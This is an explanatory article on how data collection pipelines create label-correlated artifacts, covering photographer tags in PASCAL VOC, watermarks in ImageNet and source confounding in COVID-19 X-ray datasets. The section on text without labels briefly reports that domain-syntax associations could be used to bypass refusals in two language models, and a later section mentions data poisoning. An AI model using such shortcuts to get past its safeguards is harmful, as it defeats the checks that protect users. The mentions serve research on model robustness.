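# How data collection pipelines introduce label-correlated artifacts into training sets

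## What a collection artifact is and why test scores hide it

Machine-learning systems usually start from a labelled dataset, a collection of examples, such as photographs, each with a label naming what it shows. A classifier is a program that predicts an example's label, and training adjusts the program until its predictions agree with the labels in the dataset. Before training, developers commonly split the dataset at random into a larger training set, which they use to train the classifier, and a smaller test set, which they keep back. Test accuracy is the share of test examples that the classifier labels correctly. Large general-purpose models, including the language models behind chatbots, start instead from a pretraining corpus, a huge body of mostly unlabelled text or images, mostly from the web.

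A collection artifact is a feature that data have because of how someone gathered or processed them, not because of what the label names. For example, photographers stamp their names on pictures, scanners add their own noise and contrast, and web pages come with menus and footers. Many artifacts are harmless. The ones that matter appear more often with one label than with another, because a classifier can then learn the artifact instead of what the label names and still score well on its test.

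### A definition and an example

Let Y stand for the label and A for some attribute of an example, such as whether a photograph has a name tag in the corner. The attribute is label-correlated when, for some label y and some value a,

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y),

where both probabilities are proportions within the dataset. Knowing the attribute changes the probability of the label. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, a method for finding such features in text classifiers, use this inequality as their definition of a data artifact. By itself it casts a wide net. A mane also raises the probability of "horse", and a classifier ought to use it. Whether an attribute is a collection artifact depends on its origin, and for that someone has to know the history of the dataset; the counts alone cannot settle it.

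In a hypothetical dataset, 200 of the 1,000 pictures of horses carry a photographer's tag, compared with 4 of the 4,000 pictures of other things.

| | Tag | No tag | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Something else | 4 | 3,996 | 4,000 |
| Share that are horses | 98% | 17% | 20% |

Before looking at a picture, the chance that it shows a horse is 20%. If the picture has a tag, the chance is 98%.

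### Why a random split does not reveal it

Suppose the team sets aside 1,000 of these images at random as a test set. On average, it will contain 200 horses, 40 of them tagged, and 800 other pictures, 0.8 of them tagged. The tag predicts "horse" as well in the test set as it did in training. A classifier that recognises 70% of horses by their shape and also labels every tagged picture a horse would find all 40 tagged horses and 112 of the 160 untagged ones, or 76% of the total. In untagged photographs from elsewhere, it would find 70% of horses, and on a website that puts the same tag on pictures of dogs, it would label every tagged dog a horse. Only tagged pictures of something other than a horse could reveal this error, and the test set has fewer than one on average.

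Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, described many failures like this one as shortcut learning. Training and test data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when the same process generated and sampled both, as in a random split. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on i.i.d. test data but fails on data generated or sampled differently. The researchers trained a small neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to chance when position no longer predicted the shape. Classifying by shape would also have worked on the original pictures, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Because all three rules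 work on i.i.d. data, we can't determine from an i.i.d. test score which one the network learned.

Spurious correlations also distort the choice between models. Developers tune their settings on another held-out portion of the data, the validation set. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that validation and test sets often share the training set's spurious correlations, so a misleadingly high score persists from tuning to evaluation. *SpurBreast* (2025), a dataset of breast MRI scans, deliberately builds such a correlation into its training and validation data, where every positive scan has one chosen property and every negative scan has another. The test data lack this link, so a model that relied on it loses its advantage there.

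Nor does collecting more data help, if the method of collection stays the same. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, worked out why with a simple model. Take a feature that, without any bias, occurs equally often with label 1 and label 0. A collector who comes across an example with the feature and label 0 throws it away with probability r. For every example with label 1 that stays, 1 − r examples with label 0 stay, so that

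P(Y = 1 | feature present) = 1 / (2 − r).

This is one half when r is 0, two thirds when r is 0.5, and 91% when r is 0.9. It does not depend on the size of the dataset, so a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the biased value.

### How pipelines create the correlation

People often choose where to collect examples based on the label. A team that needs horse pictures searches for "horse" and collects signed work by professional horse photographers, while its pictures of chairs and cats come from elsewhere. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe copyright marks on horse pictures that went unnoticed for years in a well-known image benchmark. The label can also affect the wording of examples that people write to order, since their instructions may nudge them towards particular words.

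Pooling sources with different label rates has the same effect, even if each source is internally consistent. Entrants in the 2008 KDD Cup, a data-mining contest, had to detect breast cancer from measurements of medical images. The winning team found that patients' ID numbers predicted the disease (Perlich, Melville and colleagues, *Breast Cancer Identification*, 2008). Cancer was present in 36% of the 254 patients with IDs below 20,000, 1% of the 414 with IDs between 100,000 and 500,000, and 1.7% of the 1,044 with IDs above 4,000,000. The team suspected that the data came from a mixture of medical institutions; the organisers later explained that they had combined different time periods to obtain more positive cases. When groups with different cancer rates share a dataset, anything that identifies a patient's group also predicts cancer. One task was to list patients who were certainly healthy.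 On the training data, the team's models typically put a cancer patient among the first 200 or so when they didn't use the ID, while the first one came at around 1,100 when they did.

An artifact can also become linked to a label after collection, when a processing or filtering step treats groups differently. If a script crops the bottom edge from one website's pictures, and that website supplied most of the horse pictures, the unusual picture shape becomes a sign of "horse". *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) flagged a comparable risk in intensive-care records prepared for predicting deaths, where a negative placeholder number stands in for a missing temperature. A model can easily read the placeholder, and whether staff took a temperature may well depend on the patient's condition.

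Processing can leave traces in images that people can't see. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built a simple detector of manufacturing defects on images resized with a crude algorithm, then switched to one that smooths images as it resizes them. Image quality improved, but the share of defects that the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, because it had relied on fine detail that the smoothing removed. Resizing did not differ between defective and normal images in this experiment, but the result shows how easily a model comes to rely on the traces it leaves. If a dataset used a different resizer for each class, those traces would identify the class.

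*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) simulates three closely related mechanisms in text: a feature caused by the label, a hidden common cause of the feature and the label, and biased selection of examples. In a dataset pooled from several sources, the source is the common cause, and filtering is a form of selection.

### When the correlation does harm

An artifact can mislead a model only if it predicts the label and the model can detect it in the input. Drenkow and colleagues call these properties utility and detectability and propose ways to measure both. If the team with the horse pictures crops out every tagged corner before training, the tag still correlates with the label in the original files, but the classifier can't detect it.

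Models differ considerably in how much they rely on the same artifact. RVL-CDIP is a standard benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco litigation, sorted into 16 categories such as letter and invoice. About 92% of the pages bear an identification code from the legal proceedings, and pages with neighbouring numbers tend to belong to the same category. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, trained a classifier on features of the codes alone and reached 69% accuracy, where chance is about 6%. They then erased the codes from the test pages and measured how other models performed. The accuracy of Donut, which works from the page image, fell from 95.2% to 84.2%. DocXClassifier, another image model, fell only from 94.0% to 93.2%. A simple classifier based on word frequencies fell only from 88.9% to 88.8%, presumably because a code that hardly ever recurs is useless as a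 word to count. AlexNet, an older image network, dropped from 89.3% to 84.9% but recovered to 88.5% when they retrained it on pages without codes, so the rest of the page contained nearly enough information to match its original accuracy.

Ordinary training does nothing to discourage such reliance. As the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out, a classifier receives images and labels but no explanation of what makes a horse a horse. It can therefore use any feature that reduces its errors. How easily a feature can be extracted also affects how much a model relies on it. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) made synthetic datasets with two features, one that indicated the correct label 90% of the time and another that was less reliable but easier to extract. Linear models weighted the two roughly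 as they should. Networks with even one nonlinear layer relied too heavily on the easy feature, and when it was easy enough, they relied on it more than on the reliable one. In a version with pictures, making one coloured shape larger than the other was enough to cause this.

A particular model may not use an artifact, even one that is predictive and readable. Ravuru and Srivastava studied MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never" is much more common in contradictions. The researchers tested whether models depended on cues like this by editing each cue out of a sentence while preserving the logical relation, and checking whether the prediction changed. Of ten candidate features, nine influenced the language model BERT, but only six influenced RoBERTa, which the researchers had trained on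 the same data.

### Text without labels

The definition also applies to a pretraining corpus, even though it has no column of labels. Language models train by predicting the next word, so each next word acts as the label Y for the text before it. If a website prints the same footer under every article, the footer's opening words predict the rest almost perfectly, solely because the site's template repeats them.

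A text's domain, or subject area, can also take the place of the label. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, 2025) found that language models learn to associate domains with sentence patterns (frequent sequences of parts of speech), and that this association sometimes overrides the meaning of the words. The association lowered the performance of OLMo-2 models on questions about entities. In a case study, it could also be used to bypass refusals in OLMo-2-7B Instruct and GPT-4o. The decision to keep or discard a document can take the label's place too. Many pipelines make this decision with a quality classifier, a small model that scores web pages, and a page layout that raises the chance of "keep" fits the formula just as the photographer's tag does.

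What a model learns in pretraining carries over to the systems built on it. Kauffmann and colleagues examined CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and found that it rated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because both had a text logo in the corner. A truck classifier built on CLIP scored 85.0% on the original pictures and 80.5% after they added a logo to every picture. Two other pretrained models relied on the truck itself. Kauffmann and colleagues argue that the difference comes from CLIP's training task, since text in a picture often helps match it to a caption.

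### Faults that look similar

RVL-CDIP has label errors, duplicate pages and a collection artifact, which are separate faults. Larson and Leach found errors in about 10.5% of its labels, and 35.2% of its test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. Label errors affect particular examples, whereas an artifact can run through a dataset in which every label is right. Duplicates raise scores because the model can recall pages from its training. Even if someone corrected all the labels and deleted all the duplicates, a model could still infer the category from the identification codes.

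Duplicates are one form of test-set leakage in the narrow sense, where information about the test set reaches the model during training. *REFORMS* (2023), a reporting checklist for science based on machine learning, defines leakage more broadly, as any spurious relationship between features and target that arises from collection, sampling, pre-processing or modelling. This definition includes collection artifacts. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) also uses the word broadly, and counts 329 affected papers in 17 fields.

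The patient IDs in the KDD Cup data are a borderline case between leakage and a collection artifact. Perlich and colleagues called them leakage, but no test information had entered the training data, and the ID ranges also predicted cancer in the contest's separate test set. The choice of term affects the remedy, because someone who sees only a leaky column will delete it and stop. To check whether deleting the IDs would have been enough, the team tried to predict a patient's ID group from the 117 image measurements that the contest supplied, using only image regions without cancer. They succeeded for two of the groups, with scores of 0.865 and 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The measurements also contained information about the source of the data, so "collection artifact" is the better description.

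In data poisoning, an attacker deliberately plants a correlation so that the trained model will respond to it. The same formula describes both this and an accidental artifact. An attacker can choose a feature that is hard to find, but an accidental artifact results from how the pipeline works, so someone who knows the pipeline has some idea where to look.

Cows stand on grass because they eat it, so a random sample of the world's cows would still show a correlation between cows and grass. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls such correlations world-induced and contrasts them with sampling-induced ones, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on pictures of waterbirds. Grass can still be a shortcut, and Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that fail on a cow at the beach. A correlation can also have both sources. If photographers prefer cows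 in pasture to cows in sheds, for instance, their pictures exaggerate a real correlation. For language, Gardner and colleagues use a very strict definition of a spurious correlation. Favourable film reviews do contain the word "amazing" more often, and they accept that a practical sentiment classifier may use this. In a test of understanding, however, they count the correlation as spurious, because a competent reader would not judge a review by one word.

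## Searching for images by class name

A common way to build a labelled image dataset is to search for each class name on a search engine or photo site and have people remove the pictures that don't fit. Researchers built PASCAL VOC and ImageNet, for years the standard tests of object recognition, this way. Other researchers later found copyright tags on pictures of horses in PASCAL VOC and Chinese watermarks on pictures of cartons in ImageNet, although people had checked the pictures in both datasets.

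### How PASCAL VOC and ImageNet found their pictures

The 2007 dataset for PASCAL VOC, a yearly competition, consists of 9,963 photographs covering 20 classes, from aeroplanes to television sets. According to *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues chose search words for each class by free association. The 22 entries for "horse" include "foal", "stable" and "cart", but also "jump", "dressage", "steeplechase" and "equestrian". A script picked a query at random, requested 100,000 matches from the photo-sharing site Flickr, downloaded one of them at random, and repeated the process with another query until it had enough pictures. The team retrieved 500,000 pictures in a few hours, with no limit on the number per query or class and no restriction on the date or photographer.

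A script chose the images because the 2006 dataset had included photographs that researchers took specifically to show certain objects, which tended to be large, well lit and central. Strangers' snapshots vary much more. The broad search words were also meant to add variety, since a search for "living room" should return sofas as part of a room rather than posed pictures of sofas. Searching without keywords did not work because the results were overwhelmingly party scenes.

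After removing duplicates, the organisers brought annotators together at the University of Leeds, trained them on written guidelines and observed them at work. The annotators looked at 44,269 images and discarded most of them. In the rest, they drew a box around every object from the 20 classes. One of the organisers then checked each annotation. When Everingham and colleagues wrote their account, users had reported only one error, a viewpoint marked as unspecified instead of frontal.

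ImageNet is far larger, and its best-known subset has 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training pictures. It takes its classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team sent the synonyms for each class to several image search engines. Because an engine typically returns a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, they made extra queries by adding a word from a parent class, so they searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet". They then translated the queries into other languages, including Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using WordNets in those languages.

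Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, received sets of these pictures with the class definition and a Wikipedia link, and marked the pictures that contained the object. Several workers voted on each picture, and the team required more agreement for difficult classes such as Burmese cats than for cats in general. When the researchers checked 1,500 test pictures, they found 5 errors, an accuracy of 99.7%.

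### What the checkers were checking

The search query determined the label in advance. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that a picture found by searching for "whippet" could enter the dataset only with the label "whippet". Workers could only accept or reject the picture based on whether it contained a whippet, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) adds that they had no alternative labels to choose from, such as similar breeds. A worker who noticed a watermark had no reason to reject the picture and nowhere to record the mark. To keep the dataset diverse, the instructions even encouraged workers to accept pictures regardless of clutter.

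The PASCAL VOC annotators recorded more, including each object's position and viewpoint, whether the edge of the picture cut it off, whether another object hid part of it, and whether it was hard to recognise. These labels all describe the object, so none of them covers a tag in the corner of the photograph.

A short calculation shows why careful checking doesn't help. Let O mean that the object is present, T that the picture has a tag, and K that the checkers keep it. If they decide only by whether the object is present, and make no mistakes, then for the pictures that a given query returned

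P(T | K) = P(T | O).

The share of tagged pictures in the dataset equals the share among genuine pictures of the object, which can be higher than the share in the search results. Suppose a search for "horse" returns 1,000 pictures, of which 200 carry a professional photographer's tag. A horse appears in 190 of the tagged pictures and 560 of the untagged ones. Checking removes the pictures without a horse, which raises the tagged share from 20% to 25% (190 of 750) because the professionals' pictures more often show a horse.

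The test sets came from the same pipelines as the training sets, so they could not reveal whether a model relied on artifacts of those pipelines. PASCAL VOC split a single collection into training and test data. The ImageNet team collected new images for validation and testing but used the same strategy as for the training data.

### The copyright tag on the horses

Bach, Montavon and colleagues found such a mark in PASCAL VOC 2007 (*Analyzing Classifiers*, 2015), and several of them later examined the case in more detail (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, 2019). They compared two classifiers. One was a linear classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that describes a picture by statistics of its small patches. The other was a deep neural network trained on ImageNet and then adapted to the PASCAL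 VOC classes.

The Fisher vector classifier and the network looked about equally good at recognizing horses, with average precisions of 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network. Average precision is high when a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above those without.

The researchers then used layer-wise relevance propagation to see which parts of a picture each classifier relied on. The method divides the classifier's output score f(x) among the pixels of the picture, so that

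f(x) = Σ Rₚ,

where Rₚ is the contribution of pixel p. It starts from the score and works backwards through the classifier, at each step sharing the relevance among the inputs according to how much they contributed. Plotted as a heatmap, the network's relevance lay on the horse and its rider. The Fisher vector classifier's lay almost entirely in the bottom left corner, where closer inspection revealed a copyright tag.

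Similar tags appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training and test data, or around 110 of the dataset's 561.

To test whether the Fisher vector classifier depended on the tag, Lapuschkin and colleagues edited it out of a horse picture that the classifier had recognised. The classifier no longer detected a horse, while the network's output for the same picture hardly changed. They also put a sports car on a green meadow, and the classifier correctly detected no horse until they pasted the tag into the corner. These tests used individual pictures, so they don't show how many horses the classifier would miss if someone removed every tag. Its reliance on tags was general, though. Averaged over the class, the relevance was still concentrated at the bottom left, and automatic clustering of the heatmaps, a method for auditing datasets, separated out two groups of horse pictures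 that the classifier recognised by their tags.

The classifier's scores for other animals were already a little suspicious:

| Class | Fisher vectors | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Cat | 59.92% | 81.10% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Cow | 47.60% | 61.10% |
| Bird | 45.90% | 80.77% |
| Dog | 42.28% | 76.17% |

A method that does poorly on cows and dogs but almost matches a neural network on horses may be detecting something other than the horse. This pattern isn't proof, since some classes are easier than others, but it would have been a reason to check what the method was detecting.

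Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why only one of the classifiers relied on the tag. The network had already learned what horses look like from ImageNet, which has classes such as "zebra" and "sorrel". The Fisher vector method computes separate statistics for several areas of the picture, so a mark that is always in the same corner gets its own features. However, the comparison doesn't isolate either cause, because the researchers adapted the network using the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC and trained the Fisher vector classifier on the 2007 edition.

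The tags may have come from photographers at horse shows, although this is an inference from the collection procedure. Many of the search words for "horse" describe competitive riding. Photographers at horse shows take many pictures at one event and sign them, and the script would accept any number from the same person. Annotators saw roughly 9% of the downloaded pictures, so 110 tagged pictures in the final dataset imply something like a thousand in the download, all of which a few prolific photographers could have supplied.

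Lapuschkin and colleagues think the tags went unnoticed for so long because people who assess such pictures focus on the objects they expect to see.

### Chinese watermarks on cartons and brooms

Researchers had also linked Chinese watermarks in ImageNet to its "carton" class. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) asked whether other classes had the same problem. They took 1,000 ImageNet pictures, removed two that already had Chinese watermarks, and made four copies of the remaining 998. They added a random string of seven symbols to each picture, using one type of symbol per copy: Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters or digits.

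They ran the pictures through 20 widely used networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet to newer designs such as vision transformers. Such a network has 1,000 outputs, one per class. For each output, Bykov and colleagues computed the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that the output is higher for a randomly chosen watermarked picture than for a randomly chosen clean one. An output that ignores the watermark has an AUC of 0.5. Since a watermark can also push an output down, they measured sensitivity as

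d = max(AUC, 1 − AUC),

which runs from 0.5 for no sensitivity to 1 for perfect separation.

Bykov and colleagues found that Chinese watermarks had a much stronger effect than watermarks in the other three scripts. Besides "carton", the affected classes included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". Nearly all the networks had some highly sensitive outputs, and GoogLeNet had 285, more than a quarter of its classes. Some outputs fell when Chinese characters appeared, so the networks had also learned to use the absence of a watermark as evidence for certain classes.

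The contrast between the scripts is the best evidence that this is an artifact. With Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits, the most responsive classes were ones like "web site" and "book jacket". Text is a useful cue for those classes because web pages and book covers have writing on them, but brooms don't normally have Chinese writing on them. If the networks were reacting to any overlaid text, a broom detector should have responded just as strongly to the other scripts.

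Even when d is high, a network may not call every watermarked picture a broom, because its output for another class may still be higher. But watermarks do change predictions. Bykov and colleagues cite an average performance drop of 10.6% when transparent Chinese watermarks are added to ImageNet's validation pictures. The figure comes from the study that introduced ImageNet-W, a test set of ImageNet pictures with added watermarks. In the same study, mitigating one shortcut could make a model rely more on another.

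The watermarks matter beyond ImageNet because developers often reuse a trained network for another task and retrain only its last layer. When Bykov and colleagues did this with DenseNet-161 and a different set of 256 classes, some of the new outputs also responded to Chinese characters. Leaving out the 0.5% of internal features most sensitive to watermarks greatly reduced the problem.

Cartons, monitors, brooms, aprons and safes are all goods for sale, and sellers often watermark their product photographs. Queries in Chinese may well have brought in such pictures for these classes and not for, say, wild birds. This, too, is an inference, because Russakovsky and colleagues describe the translation of the queries without mentioning watermarks, and an English query can also return pictures from Chinese websites. A record of which query produced each picture would show whether the Chinese queries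 were responsible.

### Overlaid words and newer image models

Many developers now build classifiers on general-purpose image models that learned from much larger collections. In *SWORDBENCH*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) tested how three of these models, CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2, respond to overlaid text. They adapted ImageNet-W to ten classes, replacing its Chinese characters with English words. They trained a small classifier on top of each model, watermarking the training pictures with the name of the correct class to make the classifier more sensitive to such marks. They then put the wrong word on the test pictures.

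| Test pictures | Overlaid word | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | "husky" | −42% | −16% | 0% |
| Goldfish | "church" | −24% | −12% | 0% |

The figures are changes in accuracy, and with 50 test pictures per class, the largest corresponds to 21 of the 50 cat pictures. The researchers chose these two pairs because the wrong word lowered accuracy especially sharply, and the models had been deliberately trained to associate the words with the classes, so the results don't show how often watermarks mislead these models in ordinary use. They also don't show whether the models still associate Chinese characters with cartons.

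The difference between the models is more informative, because all three classifiers had the same opportunity to learn the shortcut. CLIP and SigLIP were trained to match images with text, while DINOv2 was trained on images alone. Zaigrajew and colleagues suspect that this is why DINOv2 did not respond to the words. Kauffmann and colleagues explained CLIP's reaction to logos on garbage trucks similarly. The overlaid word was an equally useful clue in all three training sets, but DINOv2 probably preserves less of the information a classifier needs to detect it.

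### Context that comes with the query

A query can also return images that show objects in their typical setting. In PASCAL VOC, the Fisher vector classifier recognised boats mainly by the water at the bottom of the picture. It also used the sky to recognise aeroplanes and show-jumping hurdles to recognise horses. Given a picture of a shipwreck on land, it predicted "aeroplane", whereas the neural network still found evidence of a boat in the wreck's outline.

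Bach and colleagues measured this dependence using the boxes that the annotators had drawn around the objects. They divided the average positive relevance per pixel outside the box by the average inside it:

μ = (mean relevance outside the box) / (mean relevance inside the box).

A high μ means the classifier relies on the object's surroundings. For the Fisher vector classifier, μ was especially high for boats and aeroplanes. The network generally had lower values, except for furniture such as chairs, sofas and dining tables, which often appear together. The measure is inexact because the box around a slanting aeroplane also contains plenty of sky.

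Boats are usually on water, so part of the correlation comes from the world, but the collectors' search words probably strengthened it. The words for "boat" included "water", "canal", "river", "stream", "lake", "beach" and "marina", but none that would specifically find a boat on a trailer or in a shed. The list for "aeroplane" included "flying", but also "airport" and "hangar". These broad queries found objects in natural surroundings, but the surroundings were the ones that came to mind when someone thought of the object. Measuring how much the queries added to the correlation would require a comparison with boat pictures collected without those words.

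Later processing can also turn context into an artifact. The neural network needed square images, so Lapuschkin and colleagues filled the missing area by repeating the pixels at the edge. For aeroplanes, this usually produced a uniform blue border. The network learned to use the border as a sign of an aeroplane, and its output changed considerably when they filled the area differently. They missed this when inspecting the heatmaps by hand and found it only through the automatic clustering.

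### Misleading cues in vision-language models

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, learn from collections too large for anyone to list every misleading correlation. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore started from a model's mistakes. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks, and it answered 11,225 wrongly. They then used GPT-4o to flag 1,717 mistakes that might come from a misleading feature, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these.

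The researchers then generated images to test each explanation. For example, if the explanation was that a model had predicted rain because of an umbrella, they generated ten sunny scenes with an umbrella and ten without. They kept a case only if the suspected object lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by at least 30 percentage points, which left 124 cases. In many of them, the model had relied on an object that usually accompanies the wrong answer, such as ski poles held by someone walking. In others, the most prominent thing in the image had distracted the model.

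| Questions | Range across 15 models | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| The 124 original pictures | 15.3–37.9% | 40.7% |
| Artificial pictures with the misleading feature | 23.4–51.5% | 40.7% |
| Other questions from the same benchmarks | 64.0–85.5% | 40.7% |

All 15 models scored below chance on the original pictures. A confused model should score near chance, so lower scores suggest that something led the models to particular wrong answers. Yang and colleagues started from GPT-4o's mistakes when selecting the pictures, which exaggerates the problem, and GPT-4o accordingly scored only 15.3%. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was not used in the selection, scored only 27.4%. The artificial pictures are a somewhat fairer test, and the best model on them, o4-mini, scored 51.5%, compared with 82.0% on ordinary questions.

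The models did better when warned about misleading features. Telling GPT-4o to describe possible ones before answering raised its score on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9%, which is still barely above chance. The models tested date from spring 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

These errors are similar to recognising a boat by the water, but their origin is less clear. People carry ski poles mostly when they ski, although the training pictures may exaggerate this. The tests show that the models rely on such cues, but they don't show how the cues got into the data.

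### What a collector can vary

The PASCAL VOC organisers found that their dataset contained an unusual number of Christmas trees and winter scenes, because they had run their searches in January 2007 and Flickr returned the most recent matches first. For the 2008 edition, they added a random date to each query. Dataset collectors can similarly vary other things that a search holds constant by default, such as the website, the language and the type of event.

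Using more search terms doesn't necessarily make the images more varied. PASCAL VOC used 22 terms for "horse" but still ended up with many pictures from horse shows, because several of the terms led there. Writing queries for different settings, including unusual ones, and checking where the results come from would be more useful. For example, a collector will find few pictures of boats in dry docks without searching for them.

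Limiting the number of pictures per photographer would have dealt with the tags more directly. If one person had taken all 110 or so tagged horse pictures, a limit of five would have reduced the share of tagged pictures from about 20% to about 1%. If ten photographers had taken them, the same limit would have left 50 tagged pictures, or 10%. This requires storing the photographer and website with each picture, and the PASCAL VOC script did save Flickr's metadata. The limit would do little about the hurdles, however, since different people photograph the same kind of event.

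Collectors can also balance the sources across classes. If 5% of the pictures in every class had a Chinese watermark, a classifier couldn't use the watermark to predict the label. The ImageNet team translated queries for its classes in general, but the same search method can return watermarked product photographs for one class and unmarked snapshots for another. Collectors therefore need to compare the pictures they obtained for each class, not just the queries they sent.

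All of this reduces the number of pictures, and rare classes have the fewest to spare. The PASCAL VOC organisers struggled so much to find sheep that, towards the end, they told annotators to discard every picture that didn't contain one of the scarce classes. They still finished with only 193 pictures of sheep. A strict cap on pictures per photographer could have left them with fewer, while a loose one might have let a few photographers supply most of the class.

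## Building one dataset from several sources

When a search finds too few examples of a rare class, a team may take that class from one collection and the common classes from another. In the extreme case, every class comes from a different source, and a classifier can label every example correctly just by recognising its source.

Let S be the source of an example, and let Y = 1 mark the rare class. For any attribute A, such as high contrast,

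P(Y = 1 | A = a) = Σₛ P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) × P(S = s | A = a).

If one source supplied all the examples of the rare class and nothing else, the first factor is 1 for that source and 0 for the others, which leaves

P(Y = 1 | A = a) = P(S = rare-class source | A = a).

When each class comes from a different source, the source determines the label, so anything that distinguishes the sources, such as the scanner, the file format or the patients' age, predicts the label exactly as well as it predicts the source. Researchers built datasets this way for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays and for detecting AI-generated images. In the KDD Cup data, by contrast, a patient's group gave only partial information about the diagnosis.

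### COVID-19 X-rays

In early 2020, laboratory tests for COVID-19 were scarce, and many researchers trained networks to recognise the disease on chest X-rays. The large public X-ray collections predated the virus and could supply only negatives, so the positives came from new repositories. A popular one, GitHub-COVID, consisted mostly of images cropped from scientific papers.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt a typical dataset of the period in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They took COVID-19 positives from GitHub-COVID, which had 408 X-rays, and negatives from ChestX-ray14, which had 112,120 X-rays from a single US hospital. They call this near worst-case confounding because any systematic difference between the two sources correlates perfectly with the diagnosis.

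The researchers also built a second dataset from more closely matched sources. Its negatives (from PadChest) and positives (from BIMCV-COVID-19+) both came from the Valencia region of Spain, and a shared research team had published both collections. The researchers trained networks on each dataset, then tested them on held-out X-rays from the same dataset and on X-rays from the other one. For both sets of networks, the AUC exceeded 0.99 on the dataset used for training, but it fell to 0.76 and 0.70 on the other dataset. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost 47% and 60% of their apparent advantage over guessing.

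Overly complex networks could also cause a drop like this, but simpler models did no better. Another possible cause is that the papers may have printed unusually clear cases, while the Spanish positives included patients who had tested positive but had normal-looking lungs. To check this, DeGrave and colleagues counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained.

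The two Spanish sources came from the same region but differed in other ways. BIMCV-COVID-19+ covered more hospitals and a different period. Front-to-back views, which hospitals use for patients too ill to stand, made up 58.1% of its X-rays, compared with 4.7% in PadChest. In the first dataset the difference was reversed, with 26% in GitHub-COVID and 40% in ChestX-ray14. If a network learned to associate the view with COVID-19 from one dataset, that association would have been wrong in the other.

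### What the networks looked at

DeGrave and colleagues made heatmaps of what their networks relied on. Some highlighted the lungs, but many instead highlighted laterality markers (letters that show which side is left or right), arrows and other annotations, or the edges of the image. They also trained a second kind of network to make negative X-rays look positive and vice versa. It changed the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added and removed markers and altered the borders.

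To check that the markers mattered, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose from about one in a million to 50%. The network still classified the positive X-ray as positive, but its estimated odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280. At most four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive ones, also raised the score, but not enough to change the diagnosis. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the network used the markers, but not how much of its accuracy depended on them.

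Some shortcuts also work on data from new sources. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray in data from other hospitals. For example, if more men than women have COVID-19 in both the training and external data, a network can gain accuracy on both by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues therefore attribute only a minority of their networks' performance to signs of the disease, and warn that even an external test can overestimate performance.

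### X-rays with the lungs blacked out

A simpler experiment removes the lungs altogether. Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, collected 144 X-rays from the repository that became the main source of COVID-19 images and combined them with three older datasets, one of which consisted of children's X-rays. They resized each image so that its shorter side was 360 pixels and covered the centre with a black square of 300 by 300 pixels. Then they trained AlexNet to say which dataset each image came from. (This is a partial-input baseline, a method that also works for auditing other labelled datasets.)

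The AUC was 0.928 for the hardest pair of datasets and at least 0.987 for every other pair. The network correctly named the source of 88 of the 144 COVID-19 images. Maguolo and Nanni then tried to make the datasets look more alike by evening out the contrast and cropping the images to similar proportions. They also used a smaller black square. The number of correctly identified COVID-19 images fell to 59, but the lowest AUC was still 0.921.

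The experiment measures how much information about the source is available outside the lungs, but it does not test whether a particular published model used that information. It probably underestimates the total in the image, since the black square also hides any traces of the source in the centre.

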